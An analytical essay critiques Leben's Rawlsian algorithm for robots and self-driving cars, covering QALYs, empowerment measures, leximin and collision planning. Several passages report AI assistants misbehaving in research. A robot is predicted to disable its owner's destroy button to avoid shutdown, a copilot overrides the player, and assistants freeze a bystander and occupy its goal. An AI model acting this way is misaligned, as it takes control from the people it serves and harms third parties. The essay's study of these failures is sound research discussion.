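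Rawls drew up his list for a society's basic institutions and wrote that its suitability for other comparisons was a separate matter. He observed that we choose birthday presents by what our friends want, while doctors go by what would restore a patient to health and how urgently she needs it. On that view, a care robot should start from medical need because it is doing a doctor's job. This seems a better starting point for Leben's robot than a theory of what citizens owe each other, but it does not help with the car, which has no comparable relationship with the pedestrian.

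### The same goods for different people

Sen objects that people get very different amounts of use out of the same goods. He describes a disabled man who gets less satisfaction from any given income than other people do. A utilitarian dividing a fixed sum may give him less, because the money produces more satisfaction elsewhere. Rawls's principle does not adjust his share for his disability. Rawls had defended this by warning that hard cases can distract our moral perception, and Sen answered that leaving them out may guarantee the opposite mistake. Sen also thinks the problem extends beyond hard cases, because people's needs vary with their health, climate, working conditions and body size.

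Sen calls Rawls's approach fetishistic because it treats goods as the advantage itself, when the advantage lies in what people can do with them. He proposes comparing basic capabilities, such as being able to move about, get enough nourishment, find clothing and shelter, and take part in community life. Rawls partly conceded the point in a note to his essay in Sen and Williams, suggesting that Sen's capabilities might be an essential complement to primary goods for special medical needs.

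Leben's list partly matches Sen's approach, because it includes perception and movement, which are capabilities. It also includes essential resources, which are not capabilities, and the difference could matter in a rescue. Suppose the rescue robot has room for either a woman's wheelchair or a neighbour's stock of food. The wheelchair may be worth no more than the food as a resource, but if she cannot leave her bed without it and the neighbour can get food elsewhere, losing the wheelchair is far worse. The robot can take this into account only if its designers have it record what each object enables its owner to do.

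Sen then changes the example so that the disabled man is as contented as anyone else, perhaps because he has a jolly disposition. Most people would still think he had a claim to help with moving about. This counts in favour of Leben's approach of tracking goods, since a machine that predicted satisfaction instead might neglect an injury because the patient was likely to bear it cheerfully.

Sen also thinks Rawls went too far in giving happiness and suffering no direct role. The same objection applies to Leben, who says his theory isn't based on pleasures and pains and leaves pain off his list. If two treatments offer the same survival and recovery but one is agonising, the list gives the robot no reason to prefer the less painful one, unless its designers count freedom from pain as part of health. They should, because freedom from severe pain passes Leben's own test. Nearly everyone wants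 to avoid agony, and people in agony can pursue very little else.

A designer who switched to capabilities would still have to decide how much each one counts. Sen admits that their relative importance depends partly on a society's conventions, so a robot built for one country might need different weights in another.

Richard Arneson questioned the use of such lists more generally in *Primary Goods Reconsidered* (1990). Rawls had argued in Sen and Williams that equal incomes are fair both to a person satisfied with milk, bread and beans and to one distraught without expensive wines, because citizens can adjust their tastes over a lifetime to what they can expect to have. Arneson replied that holding people responsible for their aims is equally consistent with comparing their opportunities to get what they themselves prefer, rather than their goods. Those opportunities can be very unequal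 between two people with the same goods.

Rawls's answer about adjustment is weaker for machines, because the unconscious woman could not have adapted her plans to a default that nobody had told her about. But Arneson's objection is also less of a threat to Leben than to Rawls. Rawls wanted institutions to go by primary goods even when they knew what people preferred, whereas Leben's machine goes by them only while it lacks that information. Without it, the machine can't use a measure of the woman's opportunities to get what she prefers, so the objection is mainly a reason to find out her preferences.

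### Urgency as a different defence

In *Preference and Urgency*, T. M. Scanlon (1975, reprinted 2003) offers a defence that does not rely on guessing people's wishes. He observes that most moral theories, including Rawls's argument from the original position, need a way to compare one person's benefits and sacrifices with another's. A standard for making these comparisons is subjective if it uses only the preferences of the people affected, and objective otherwise. Scanlon thinks we ordinarily use an objective one.

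Scanlon's best-known example is a man who would go without a decent diet to build a monument to his god. The man may care about the monument as much as other people care about eating, but his claim on strangers for help building it is weaker than his claim for help getting food would be. Scanlon allows that the man may have some claim to help with the monument, but denies that it has the weight of an urgent need.

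This standard suits the rescue robot well. If one person in the flooded building needs food and another needs help to save a half-built shrine, the robot can put the food first without assuming that the builder secretly agrees. It does not have to show that everyone ranks food above shrines, which the argument from unknown aims could not establish. The car also needs such a standard because the pedestrians' wishes conflict.

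Urgency has difficulties too. Scanlon himself thought the reasons for using an objective standard seemed inconclusive and possibly circular. We may call hunger urgent because we think strangers should relieve it, and then say they should relieve it because it is urgent. Scanlon described one way out, which Rawls found close to his own view. It treats the standard as something people construct for argument, which is useful because people with different preferences can all accept it as a basis for justifying claims to each other. Sen objects that Scanlon separates well-being too sharply from people's tastes, and argues that objective needs can count alongside preferences without replacing them. That seems right, and it lets a robot use preferences to choose between two people whose needs are equally urgent.

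Bruenig objects to using the argument against cash benefits, and his objection shows its limits. He argues that a cash transfer is the recipient's own income, not aid, so a society that thinks religious monuments are a waste of money should stop the rich from building them too. Even if he is wrong about welfare, Scanlon's example is about what a person can ask of others, and it doesn't give others control over what already belongs to that person. The unconscious woman's body is hers more clearly than any income is. Urgency explains why someone should help her, but it doesn't show that she would have to accept the help if she were awake.

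A narrower version of Leben's proposal survives these objections. When only one person's interests are at stake, the default is a guess about her wishes. A machine should rely on it when she could lose her life or a capacity that most plans require, and when preventing the loss would harm her much less than the loss itself. Severe pain should count as a loss, and the machine should drop the default once she says what she wants. When people compete for help, the default is a standard of urgency, and stated wishes should not override it so easily. Leben says the consent update matters most when the person concerned stands to lose most or when nobody else is much affected. He needs to make that a firm limit, so that the shrine's builder can give up his own place in the boat but cannot use someone else's to save the shrine. Otherwise the builder could tell the robot that losing the shrine would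 be worse for him than starving, and a rule that prioritizes the largest loss might send the robot to him first.

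## Putting numbers on health and opportunity

A default that protects people from their largest losses needs a way to tell which losses are largest. Leben expects readers to doubt this part of his proposal most. He answers that if nobody can measure primary goods, neither machines nor humans can make moral decisions. The claim about humans seems too strong, since a nurse can see that a broken hip is worse than a bruise without giving either a number. But his engine works by comparing numbers, so its designers have to supply them, and mistakes in them can change who gets hurt.

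### Survival as a measure of health

Leben measures life and health by the probability of survival. Suppose 1 in 100 pedestrians of a certain age and size survives being hit by a car at 50 miles per hour, and 95 in 100 survive at 10. The machine gives the two collisions values of 0.01 and 0.95, with more confidence the more closely the recorded cases resemble the present one. With enough records, it could also determine whether being shot is worse for a person's health than being poisoned, which is a separate question from what that person would prefer.

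He uses this measure in cars on practical grounds, since large databases already record which speeds and angles of impact killed people. He therefore places all injuries on one scale with death at the far end, though he is willing to put the most painful and disabling survivable injury there instead.

The measure works well when death is the main danger, as it is for the unconscious woman, but badly when the risk of death is similar whatever the machine does. Suppose a rescue robot can free a trapped man in two ways, one that crushes his hand and one that bruises his ribs, and he has a 0.98 chance of surviving either. The robot would treat this as a tie, and if crushing the hand raised his chance of survival to 0.981, it would crush the hand. The measure also leaves out pain and how long a survivor will live, so a 0.9 chance of surviving the night has the same value for a patient with a week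 to live as for one with forty years.

### Quality-adjusted life years

Health economists usually deal with these gaps by counting quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs. A year in full health counts as 1, death counts as 0, and a year in poorer health counts as something in between. Ten years at a quality of 0.7 are therefore worth 7 QALYs. Pain and length of life now count, and so does the crushed hand, because it lowers the quality of every year the man has left.

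Leben suggests in a note that a machine could multiply each person's chance of survival by the QALYs she has left. In his example, a person with a 0.5 chance and 30 QALYs scores 15, and a person with a 0.8 chance and 5 QALYs scores 4. He thinks someone behind the veil of ignorance would favour saving people who have more good years ahead of them.

The best-known complaint about QALYs is that they disadvantage disabled people. For example, two women of the same age might each expect to live another 40 years, but one uses a wheelchair. If the designers set the quality of her years at 0.8, she has 32 QALYs left and the other woman has 40. If a car must kill one of them, killing the wheelchair user counts as the smaller loss, so on top of being disabled, she gets less protection because of it.

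Leben worries that QALYs come close to weighing people by their social value, and he predicts public outrage, but he still thinks the original position could justify them. He treats the problem as mostly political. It looks more serious than that, because the quality weights are used both to compare outcomes for one person and to compare the value of saving different people. They are useful for the first purpose, since a person would presumably rather keep the use of her legs. It doesn't follow that her life is less worth saving if she already can't use them.

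One solution is to express each loss as a share of the QALYs the person had before. Death is then a loss of 1 for both women, while an accident that cut the second woman's QALYs from 40 to 32 would be a loss of 0.2. Lasting injuries still count, and killing the wheelchair user no longer counts as a smaller loss than killing the other woman. The drawback is that an old man's last three years count as much as a child's next seventy-five, which some people would welcome and others would find absurd.

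### Opportunity as a share of ordinary life

Opportunity is harder to measure than health, and Leben starts from the way people detect unfair hiring. If women are half the population but 1 percent of a university's faculty, something is probably restricting their opportunities. He proposes a similar test for disabilities. The designer collects a large sample of people doing ordinary things, such as raising a family, owning a home, taking a degree or working as a barista. She then compares how common a disability is in the sample and in the population:

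loss of opportunity = 1 − (share of the sample ÷ share of the population)

His example supposes that blind people make up 0.01 percent of the population but only 0.001 percent of the sample. That is a tenth of their expected share, so the shortfall is 90 percent. The book gives the restriction as 10 percent, which is the share that remains.

The figures are invented, but a machine that used the mistaken one would make terrible decisions. Leben's default weights all primary goods equally, so with the 10 percent figure, a surgical robot would blind a patient to spare her an 11 percent risk of death. The correct figure causes the opposite problem, because the robot would accept an 85 percent risk of death to save her sight. Few people who have lived with blindness would think that a good choice. Survival and opportunity both run from 0 to 1, but a loss of 0.9 on one scale isn't necessarily equal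 to a loss of 0.9 on the other. Designers would have to find out how people weigh one against the other.

Leben admits in another note that the measure cannot separate opportunities lost through blindness from those lost through discrimination against blind people. Whether this matters depends on what the machine is deciding. If it is estimating how much harm it would do by blinding a lawyer, the combined figure is the right one, because she would lose work both from being unable to read paper files and from some firms refusing to hire her.

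The combined figure is much worse for someone who is already blind. On the invented numbers, she has only 0.1 of normal opportunity left, so a robot that locked her in a room could reduce her opportunity by at most 0.1, while locking up her sighted neighbour could reduce his by 1. Part of that difference comes from employers' prejudice, so the robot would protect her less partly because other people had treated her unfairly. Leben guards against this for race and gender by withholding that information from the machine, but he lets it use information about physical disabilities.

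Better statistics could partly separate the two causes. A researcher could compare blind people in places where employers provide screen readers and obey anti-discrimination law with blind people elsewhere. She should also compare blind and sighted people of the same age, since blindness is more common in old age, when few people take degrees or start careers. The remaining gap would be closer to the effect of blindness itself, though it would still depend on the technology available at the time.

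Leben's measure also conflicts with his own account of opportunity. He writes that having the opportunity to get a job means having one's application considered, not getting the job, but his measure counts who has the job. A group might be rare in the sample because its members want other things from life. The measure also relies on population statistics, so it covers only lasting conditions and gives no figure for an hour spent behind a jammed door.

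### Counting possible futures

Empowerment, a measure of control that dates from 2005, does have a figure for the jammed door. Roughly, it counts how many different future states a person can bring about by her own actions. The exact definition comes from information theory, where the capacity of a channel is the most information that anyone can send through it. Here the channel runs from the person's actions, A, to the state of the world some steps later, S:

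empowerment = the maximum of H(S) − H(S | A)

H(S) is the uncertainty about the later state, in bits, and H(S | A) is the uncertainty that remains once her actions are known. The maximum is taken over all the ways she might choose her actions. If every action has one certain result, the formula reduces to the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinguishable results, so two results give 1 bit and four give 2 bits.

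Suppose a woman is standing on a three-by-three grid of floor squares. On each turn she can stay where she is or move one square up, down, left or right. If she walks into a wall or a heavy box, she stays put.

| Her position | Squares within one turn | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Centre | 5 | 2.32 bits |
| Corner | 3 | 1.58 bits |
| Corner, with a box blocking one exit | 2 | 1 bit |
| Corner, with boxes blocking both exits | 1 | 0 bits |

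A robot that clears one box from the last position raises her empowerment from 0 to 1 bit, and it can do this without information about where she wants to go. The figures also depend on how many turns ahead the robot calculates. Over two turns she could reach all nine squares from the centre (3.17 bits) and six from an open corner (2.58 bits).

The definition uses channel capacity instead of a simple count because a person may not control which future she gets. If she is at the centre in a faulty wheelchair that ignores the joystick and rolls at random to one of the five squares, five futures are possible, but her joystick movements carry no information about which will happen, so her empowerment is 0. If the chair could go only left or right, and went the wrong way one time in ten, she would have 0.53 bits instead of the 1 bit she would have if it always obeyed the joystick.

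### Helping without knowing the goal

*AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) tested whether a helper could rely on this measure when it did not know what a person was trying to do. In one experiment, a simulated person stood at the centre of a grid, surrounded on all four sides by blocks that only a helper could move. A helper that guessed the person's goal from her movements did best when it had only two candidate goals and one was right. She then always reached her goal, in 2.57 steps on average. When neither candidate was right, she reached it in only 55 percent of trials. The helper sometimes put a block on top of the real goal, and the person then waited beside it, giving no further clue.

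A helper that maximised her empowerment succeeded every time, though she needed 4.8 steps on average. That success rate justifies the extra steps if a machine's guesses are unreliable, but not if it can ask.

Du and colleagues also had 20 people play a video game in which they landed a spacecraft with help from a software copilot that could not see the landing site. Exact empowerment would have taken too long to compute, so the researchers rewarded the copilot for reaching states from which the craft could end up in widely varying positions. Players landed successfully 33 percent of the time with this copilot and 17 percent with one trained without the reward. They rated their control over the craft higher with the rewarded copilot, at 4.7 out of 7 compared with 3.6, but the difference was not significant after the researchers corrected for the number of questions.

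When the researchers made the reward too strong, the copilot overrode the player and hovered. Landing ends the game and removes every other option, so a machine rewarded only for keeping options open scores higher by preventing it. People often want to use up their options, for example by marrying or by spending their savings. A care robot could also make the reverse mistake if it looked only a few minutes ahead. It would reject an operation that would give a patient decades of choices, because she would have no empowerment at all while under anaesthetic.

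*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) later made the idea easier to apply, with a method that learns from experience which states tend to follow which actions. It rewards the assistant when knowing the person's action makes her future easier to predict. The reward tracks how much influence she actually exerts, which can be less than she could exert. If she always walks straight to the kitchen, her next step is already predictable, so the assistant gets no reward for keeping the hallway clear.

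### Options that nobody wants

Empowerment counts all distinguishable futures equally, whether or not anyone cares about the difference. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) gives a numerical example. A person has one of four goals and three turns in which to act. Under one robot policy she can't reach any of the goals, but she has seven switches that affect nothing she wants. On each turn she can flip one of them or none, so she has 8 choices a turn and 3 × log₂ 8 = 9 bits of empowerment. Under the other policy the switches don't work, but she can reach any of the four goals on any of the three turns, or never. That makes 13 possible histories, or 3.70 bits, so a robot that maximised empowerment would choose the first policy.

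The example is deliberately extreme. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also simulated 1,000 random environments in which every outcome was a possible goal for someone. Ranking states by empowerment in these environments gave mostly similar results to ranking them by how reliably the person could reach her goals, with a rank correlation of 0.58. Empowerment is a rough guide when most of the options matter to someone, but a real hospital bed may have dozens of settings that matter to nobody.

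Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, propose counting attainable goals instead. For each goal on a long list, the robot estimates the probability, C, that the person would reach it if she tried, with a discount for delay. It then combines them:

power = log₂ (C₁² + C₂² + C₃² + …)

Squaring the probabilities favours reliability, so four goals at even odds add up to 1, the same as one certain goal. The robot still doesn't need a theory about what this particular person wants, but it needs the list of goals, and every goal on the list counts equally. Twenty goals about the lighting in a room could outweigh one about leaving it. Primary goods might help, because a designer could give priority to goals that most other plans depend on, such as being able to move about or talk to other people.

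Even a good list could produce a robot that people would not want. An owner may want a button that can destroy her robot more than she wants the power the robot gives her. Heitzig and Potham predict that their robot would usually disable such a button, because losing the robot would permanently reduce her power.

### Other people's options

A helper can also increase one person's options by reducing someone else's. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) studies this in 400 small generated grids, each containing a user, a bystander and an assistant trained to help only the user. The table gives the share of grids in which the bystander had less empowerment with the trained assistant than with one that acted at random.

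| What the assistant could do | Trained to empower the user | Trained to infer the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

In some grids the assistant pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal and then occupied the goal itself. The 96 percent figure probably arose because the assistant treated the bystander's movements as interference and froze the bystander to stop them. The assistants trained on empowerment already modelled the bystander as moving at random, which may be why they gained less from freezing it. The choice of objective made little difference when the assistants were weak but a large one when they were powerful.

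Yang and colleagues then tried rewarding the assistant equally for the user's and the bystander's empowerment. Of 106 grids where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander, the new one increased the bystander's empowerment in 52 percent and made no significant difference in the rest. The user reached fewer goals as a result. Heitzig and Potham would go further by giving the least empowered people the most weight. With their inequality aversion set to 3, taking one person's last bit of power is never worth it, however much power seven others who start with 1 bit each would gain. This resembles Leben's concern for the person who does worst.

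The comparison with a random assistant affects what counts as a loss. In one grid, the bystander started out trapped in a corner, and the assistant left the box where it was. The bystander's situation had not changed, so this counts as a loss only because an assistant moving boxes at random would sometimes have freed the bystander.

### Losses or final positions

Leben faces the same choice of baseline when he decides who is worst off. He imagines six people whose health is scored from 0, the worst state, to 100. One person scores 90 and the others score 5 each, and the machine can take one of two actions.

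| | First person | Each of the other five | Worst result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health before | 90 | 5 | |
| First action: final level | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| First action: change | −60 | +25 | −60 |
| Second action: final level | 99 | 10 | 10 |
| Second action: change | +9 | +5 | +5 |

If the machine compares final levels, the first action is better, because its worst level is 30 and the second's is 10. If it compares changes, the second action is better, because its worst change is a gain of 5 and the first's is a loss of 60. Leben's engine picks the second action because its subtraction step makes it compare changes. Rawls's concern for those who have least, if extended to health, would favour the first.

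This dispute doesn't affect a utilitarian's choice, because the machine subtracts the same starting total from each action. The first action's total is higher by 31 either way, at 180 to 149 in levels and 65 to 34 in changes (the book gives the second action's totals as 140 and 16). For the same reason, the baseline makes no difference to a care robot with a single patient whose health is one number. It rarely matters in Leben's crashes either, since everyone on the road starts with a chance of survival close to 1.

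The choice between comparing final levels and comparing changes matters when people start from different positions, as they do once the machine counts QALYs. In Leben's example of the people with 30 and 5 QALYs, suppose the 0.5 and 0.8 are their chances of surviving if the car hits them. Hitting the first leaves them with an expected 15 and 5 QALYs, and hitting the second leaves them with 30 and 4. If the car compares final levels, it should hit the first person, because the worst result is then 5 instead of 4. If it compares changes, it should hit the second, who would lose 1 QALY where the first would lose 15.

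Leben argues for comparing changes because people behind the veil care about what they gain and lose as well as where they end up, and because it is wrong to make one person worse off to benefit others. The appeal to the veil is doubtful, since a self-interested person who might turn out to be any of the six, and who wants to avoid the worst possible health, would choose the action that guarantees her 30. The moral objection is stronger, since the first action resembles taking organs from a healthy woman without her consent to improve the lives of five patients. But that objection rests on a conviction about harming people, which does not seem to come from self-interest behind a veil.

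Comparing changes also has a serious drawback. Suppose that during a power cut a robot can run only one heater. Without heat, a healthy man's health would fall from 90 to 80, and a gravely ill woman's would fall from 5 to 0. A robot that compares changes would heat the man's room, because he would lose 10 points and she would lose only 5. Like the blind woman on the opportunity measure, she gets less protection because she has so little left to lose. If the robot compared final levels instead, it would heat her room, which is surely right.

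In the first case, the machine takes health from someone who would have kept it, while in the second it distributes help that neither person has yet. This suggests comparing people's final levels when a machine distributes help, and setting a separate limit on how much worse off it may leave anyone than if it had done nothing.

The limit can't be zero. Suppose two patients share a failing oxygen supply. If the robot leaves the valves alone, the first patient falls from 80 to 20 and the second stays at 30. If it diverts some oxygen, they end up at 60 and 25. Diverting oxygen is better whether we judge by final level or by change from the present, but a limit of zero would forbid it because the second patient loses 5. It would also forbid the skidding car from steering away from one pedestrian towards another who was more likely to survive. A designer would therefore have to choose how much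 one person may lose for another's sake, and justify that amount to the people who might lose it.

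## How the rule ranks goods and people

Under Leben's rule, a machine chooses between actions using figures for each person's health and opportunity. When one person could lose several goods, the machine compares her worst loss under each action and picks the action where that loss is smallest. When several people could lose something, it does the same with the loss of whoever would lose most under each action.

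### One person, several goods

Suppose a care robot can protect a patient from a dangerous infection in two ways, and she is too ill to say which she prefers. A drug's side effects would reduce her health by 10 units, while weeks of isolation would reduce her opportunity by 15 units. The robot gives her the drug because its worst loss is smaller.

That result depends on the size of a unit of opportunity. If the designers had scored opportunity from 0 to 50 instead of 0 to 100, the same weeks of isolation would reduce her opportunity by 7.5 units and the robot would isolate her, even though her situation would be the same.

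Leben considers adding up the losses with weights, but says no fixed weights exist because people disagree about them. One person accepts random police searches in exchange for fewer terrorist attacks, while another thinks such a society isn't worth living in. Since the robot doesn't know the patient's weights, Leben has it play safe by minimising her worst loss. But comparing a loss of 10 units of health from the drug with a loss of 15 units of opportunity from isolation already assumes a weight. If one unit of opportunity is worth k units of health to her, isolation is as bad as losing 15k units of health, and the drug is better only if k is above 2/3. Leben's default sets k at 1. A weighted sum would need the same figure, so designers have to find it under either rule.

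The rule also depends only on the largest loss. Suppose a patient would lose 10 units of each of Leben's four goods under one treatment, and 11 units of health and nothing else under another. The rule selects the first. If the four losses fell on four different people, there would be some reason for this choice, because sparing them does not help the person who loses 11. That reason does not apply when one patient bears all the losses.

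Gains are a bigger problem for the rule. Leben intends it to let a robot injure someone slightly to free her from a kidnapper. The rule allows this if the kidnapper is dragging her away, because she would lose a great deal of opportunity if the robot did nothing. But suppose he locked her in a cellar yesterday. Leben's engine measures changes from what she has now, so leaving her there counts as a change of 0. Freeing her would add 50 units of opportunity but sprain her wrist, a loss of 2 units of health. The worst change is −2 with the rescue and 0 without it, so the robot leaves her in the cellar.

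For a single person, it seems better to add up gains and losses using the best available estimate of k. A rough estimate can be enough: if k lies between 1 and 3 for nearly everyone, the drug is the right choice for nearly every patient. But if k is below 2/3 for half of them, the robot would be guessing, and it has a good reason to call a relative first.

### Several people

The rule for several people, leximin, has four steps:

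1. Find the lowest value in each action. This is the largest loss, or the smallest gain if nobody loses.
2. Keep the action whose lowest value is highest and discard the rest.
3. If several actions tie, cross out one copy of the tied value in each of them and go back to step 1.
4. If no values are left, choose at random.

In Leben's example of Ethan and Sean, the lowest changes under the three actions are −30, 14 and 16, so the third action wins at step 2. The book misprints the 16 as 14, which would make the second and third actions tie. Crossing out one 14 from each would then leave 21 for the second action and 25 for the third, so the third would still win.

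Adding up the changes would also select the third action, so this example doesn't separate leximin from utilitarianism, but another of Leben's does. Four people would get (5, 2, 9, 8) from one action and (4, 6, 5, 3) from the other. Utilitarianism picks the first because its total is 24 instead of 18, while leximin picks the second because its lowest value is 3 instead of 2.

### Why Leben changed the tie-break

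Leben's earlier rule, which he called Maximin+, crossed out every copy of a tied value instead of one. The difference shows up in a choice between (1, 2, 2) and (1, 1, 2):

| | Left of (1, 2, 2) | Left of (1, 1, 2) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin+ | 2, 2 | 2 | Another tie, then a coin toss |
| Leximin | 2, 2 | 1, 2 | The first action wins |

The two actions differ only for the second person, who gets 2 from one and 1 from the other. A machine that tosses a coin here may make her worse off without helping anybody. Leben gave up Maximin+ for this reason. He explains that he had missed the fault because he had mostly been thinking about choices that affected two people.

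Leximin always avoids this mistake. It sorts each action's values from lowest to highest, compares the two lists starting with the lowest values, and picks the action with the higher value at the first position where they differ. If one action gives everybody at least as much as the other and gives somebody more, its list is at least as high at every position and higher at one or more, so leximin picks it.

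Maximin+ can do worse than a coin toss. Given (3, −8, −8) and (−8, 2, 8), it removes every −8, compares the lowest remaining values, 3 and 2, and picks the first action, even though two people lose 8 under that action and only one does under the second. Leximin removes one −8 from each side, compares −8 with 2, and picks the second action.

The new tie-break also changed Leben's answer to the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it towards one. He scores each death as −99. Maximin+ removes all the deaths from the comparison, leaving a tie, which a coin toss settles. Leximin removes only one death from each side, so the other four deaths favour diverting the trolley. Leben still thinks Rawls would have preferred Maximin+, because Rawls's parties do not know how many people are in each position. But he has come to agree with Scanlon that a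 person has a fair complaint if their loss makes no difference because others suffer the same loss.

### Losses along the way

Leben extends the rule to sequences of actions. A chess program will sacrifice a queen to win later, but he thinks a machine should not put people through terrible harm for a better result at the end. It should judge each path by its lowest point. Here are three of the six paths in his example, with the worst-placed person's value at each of three stages:

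| Path | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Lowest point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 9 | −1 | −1 |
| B | 4 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| C | 5 | −33 | 15 | −33 |

Path C ends best, but somebody falls to −33 on the way. Path B wins with a lowest point of 4. (The book names path A as the winner, but the winning value it gives, 4, belongs to B.)

Leben reasons that spreading goods over time is no different from spreading them over people. That seems wrong when the same person goes through both the bad stage and the good one. Suppose an operation would leave a patient 20 units worse off during recovery and then 30 units better off for decades, while doing nothing would leave her 5 units worse off now and 15 later. The lowest point is −20 with the operation and −15 without it, so the robot would not operate. A patient who can speak would correct this through the consent update, but one who can't would go without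 the operation. Leben's warning is much more persuasive when one person suffers at stage 2 and another benefits at stage 3.

### Who gets rescued first

Leben applies leximin to four kinds of rescue. In the table, −99 means that someone's chance of survival falls by 99 percentage points.

| Situation | If the robot helps the first person first | If it helps the other group first | Leximin's choice |
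|---|---|---|---|
| One person against one, equal losses | 0 / −99 | −99 / 0 | Toss a coin |
| One person against two, equal losses | 0 / −99, −99 | −99 / 0, 0 | Save the two |
| One sick person, two healthy people who can wait | 0 / −50, −50 | −80 / 0, 0 | Save the sick person |
| One sick person, two healthy people who can't wait | 0 / −99, −99 | −30 / 0, 0 | Save the healthy people |

One attraction of the rule is that it produces several familiar policies. Firefighters try to save the most lives. A lifeguard swims first to the person who can't swim, and during the 2009 swine flu epidemic the United States gave priority to the people most vulnerable to the virus. There is also precedent for the last row, since military doctors in the Second World War gave scarce penicillin to the soldiers most likely to recover.

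Leximin also supports the robot's choice in a scene from the film *I, Robot*, which Leben describes without working out the case. A man and a young girl are drowning, and the robot saves the man because he is more likely to survive. Suppose he has a 50% chance if the robot goes to him, she has a 10% chance if it goes to her, and neither would survive otherwise. If death counts as a loss of 100, the expected losses are 50 and 100 if the robot goes to him, and 90 and 100 if it goes to her. The worst losses tie at 100, so leximin compares the other two and favors going to him, because 50 is less than 90. Measuring losses in QALYs could reverse this. If she had 70 QALYs left and he had 40, the worst expected loss would be 70 if the robot went to him and 63 if it went to her.

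The last two rows of the table differ mainly in whether the healthy people can wait. In the third row, raising each healthy person's loss from 79 to 81 would switch the whole priority from the sick person to them. After Hurricane Katrina in 2005, staff at Memorial Medical Center in New Orleans evacuated the sickest patients first, then reversed the order. The medical chairperson had put patients with do-not-resuscitate orders last and defended this by saying they had "least to lose". People still dispute whether the emergency was as extreme as the staff believed. A rescue robot would have to judge how extreme an emergency is from worse information, and under leximin a small error could change who gets priority.

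The rule about saving the larger group is just as fragile, because it applies only when there is an exact tie. A machine that estimates survival from crash or medical records will almost never get one. If one person stood to lose 99.1 and each member of the group 99.0, leximin would save the one person, whether the group had two members or five hundred.

### One large loss against many smaller ones

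Leben accepts the last row of the table in its strongest form. He writes that it is better to let an indefinite number of sick people die than to lose one younger, healthier person.

Two assumptions produce this result. The first is that a sick person's death counts as a loss of only 30 points, because she had only a 30 percent chance of survival. If each loss were instead measured as a share of what the person had, every death would be a total loss, the losses would tie, and the robot would save the larger group.

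The repaired rule still makes the other assumption, that no number of smaller losses can outweigh a larger one. Suppose a robot can save either one man from losing both hands or ten thousand people from losing one hand each. Under leximin, it saves the man. Because the losses are close in size, this is very hard to accept, even for someone who thinks the worst-off person deserves special concern. Leximin is plausible when the losses differ greatly in size, since few people would let someone die to spare any number of others a bruise.

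An obvious repair is to treat losses as tied when they are nearly equal, so that numbers can decide. But this can leave the machine without a best action. Suppose losses within 1 unit of each other count as tied:

| Action | People who lose | Loss for each |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 90.0 |
| B | 2 | 90.8 |
| C | 1 | 91.6 |

B beats A because the losses tie and fewer people suffer them. C beats B for the same reason. But A beats C because losses of 90.0 and 91.6 are too far apart to tie. Whichever action the robot takes, the rule ranks another above it. Rounding every loss to the nearest 5 would prevent the cycle, but then 92.4 and 92.6 would count as 90 and 95, and a tiny difference in measurement would again decide the ranking.

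A better repair is to raise each loss to a power, p, before adding:

cost = L₁ᵖ + L₂ᵖ + L₃ᵖ + …

If p is 1, the machine minimises the total loss. As p grows, larger losses count for more and the formula approaches leximin. The table shows how many smaller losses it would take to outweigh one loss of 99.

| p | Losses of 30 | Losses of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 100 |
| 2 | 11 | 9,802 |
| 3 | 36 | 970,300 |
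| 6 | 1,292 | About 941 billion |

With p at 6, the robot would never let someone die to prevent bruises, because there aren't enough people in the world for their bruises to outweigh a death. It would still save ten thousand people from losing one hand each rather than save one person from losing both, unless losing both hands was more than about 4.6 times as bad as losing one. This ranking seems closer to what most people believe than either leximin or a simple total.

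Leximin has one advantage over the formula, which is that a designer can apply it knowing only which loss is larger, not how much larger. If she doubts her measurements, she may prefer leximin even though it is cruder. But she needs the size of each loss anyway if she wants to compare health with opportunity, so the formula requires less extra information than it seems to.

### Collisions on the road

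In Leben's design for cars, the car assigns each person a harm value for each possible collision, based on speed, angle, how well protected the person is, and the person's age and size. In one of his examples, a path on which the car would hit a cyclist has a harm value of 10 for the car's passenger and 80 for the cyclist. A utilitarian car would score this path at 90, the sum of the harms, while Leben's would score it at 80, the worst harm, and a selfish car at 10, the passenger's harm.

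He accepts that in ordinary traffic all three cars would brake and steer towards open road. They would differ in how closely they passed a cyclist or a truck, and such differences add up over millions of journeys. He predicts that the utilitarian car would have fewer collisions and that his own might have fewer fatal ones. He suggests testing this by simulation.

Leben also discusses an objection from Jesse Kirkpatrick, a motorcyclist who wrote in *Slate* in 2016 that such cars would penalise riders for wearing helmets. If a car must hit one of two riders, both Leben's rule and a utilitarian one would have it hit the rider with the helmet, because she is more likely to survive. Leben is surely right that nobody would give up a helmet for this reason, since ordinary crashes are far more common than forced choices between riders. He answers the charge of unfairness less convincingly, saying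 that the car isn't aiming at anyone and that if people would choose leximin from the original position, the result is fair by definition. The rider could reply that her own precaution put her in the car's path, and that this is a reason to doubt that people would choose the rule.

The rule treats animals much worse than riders with helmets. The engine counts an animal's losses only when no human could lose any primary good. Almost every swerve adds some risk for the passengers, so a car that followed this rule strictly would hardly ever count a deer's losses.

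### A planner that mixes several rules

*An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) describes a planner, developed at the Technical University of Munich, that includes concern for the worst-affected person as one of several considerations. The planner generates many possible paths for the next few moments and estimates each road user's risk on each path. Risk is the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would do.

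The harm estimate starts with how sharply a collision would change a road user's velocity:

Δv_A = m_B / (m_A + m_B) × √(v_A² + v_B² − 2 v_A v_B cos α)

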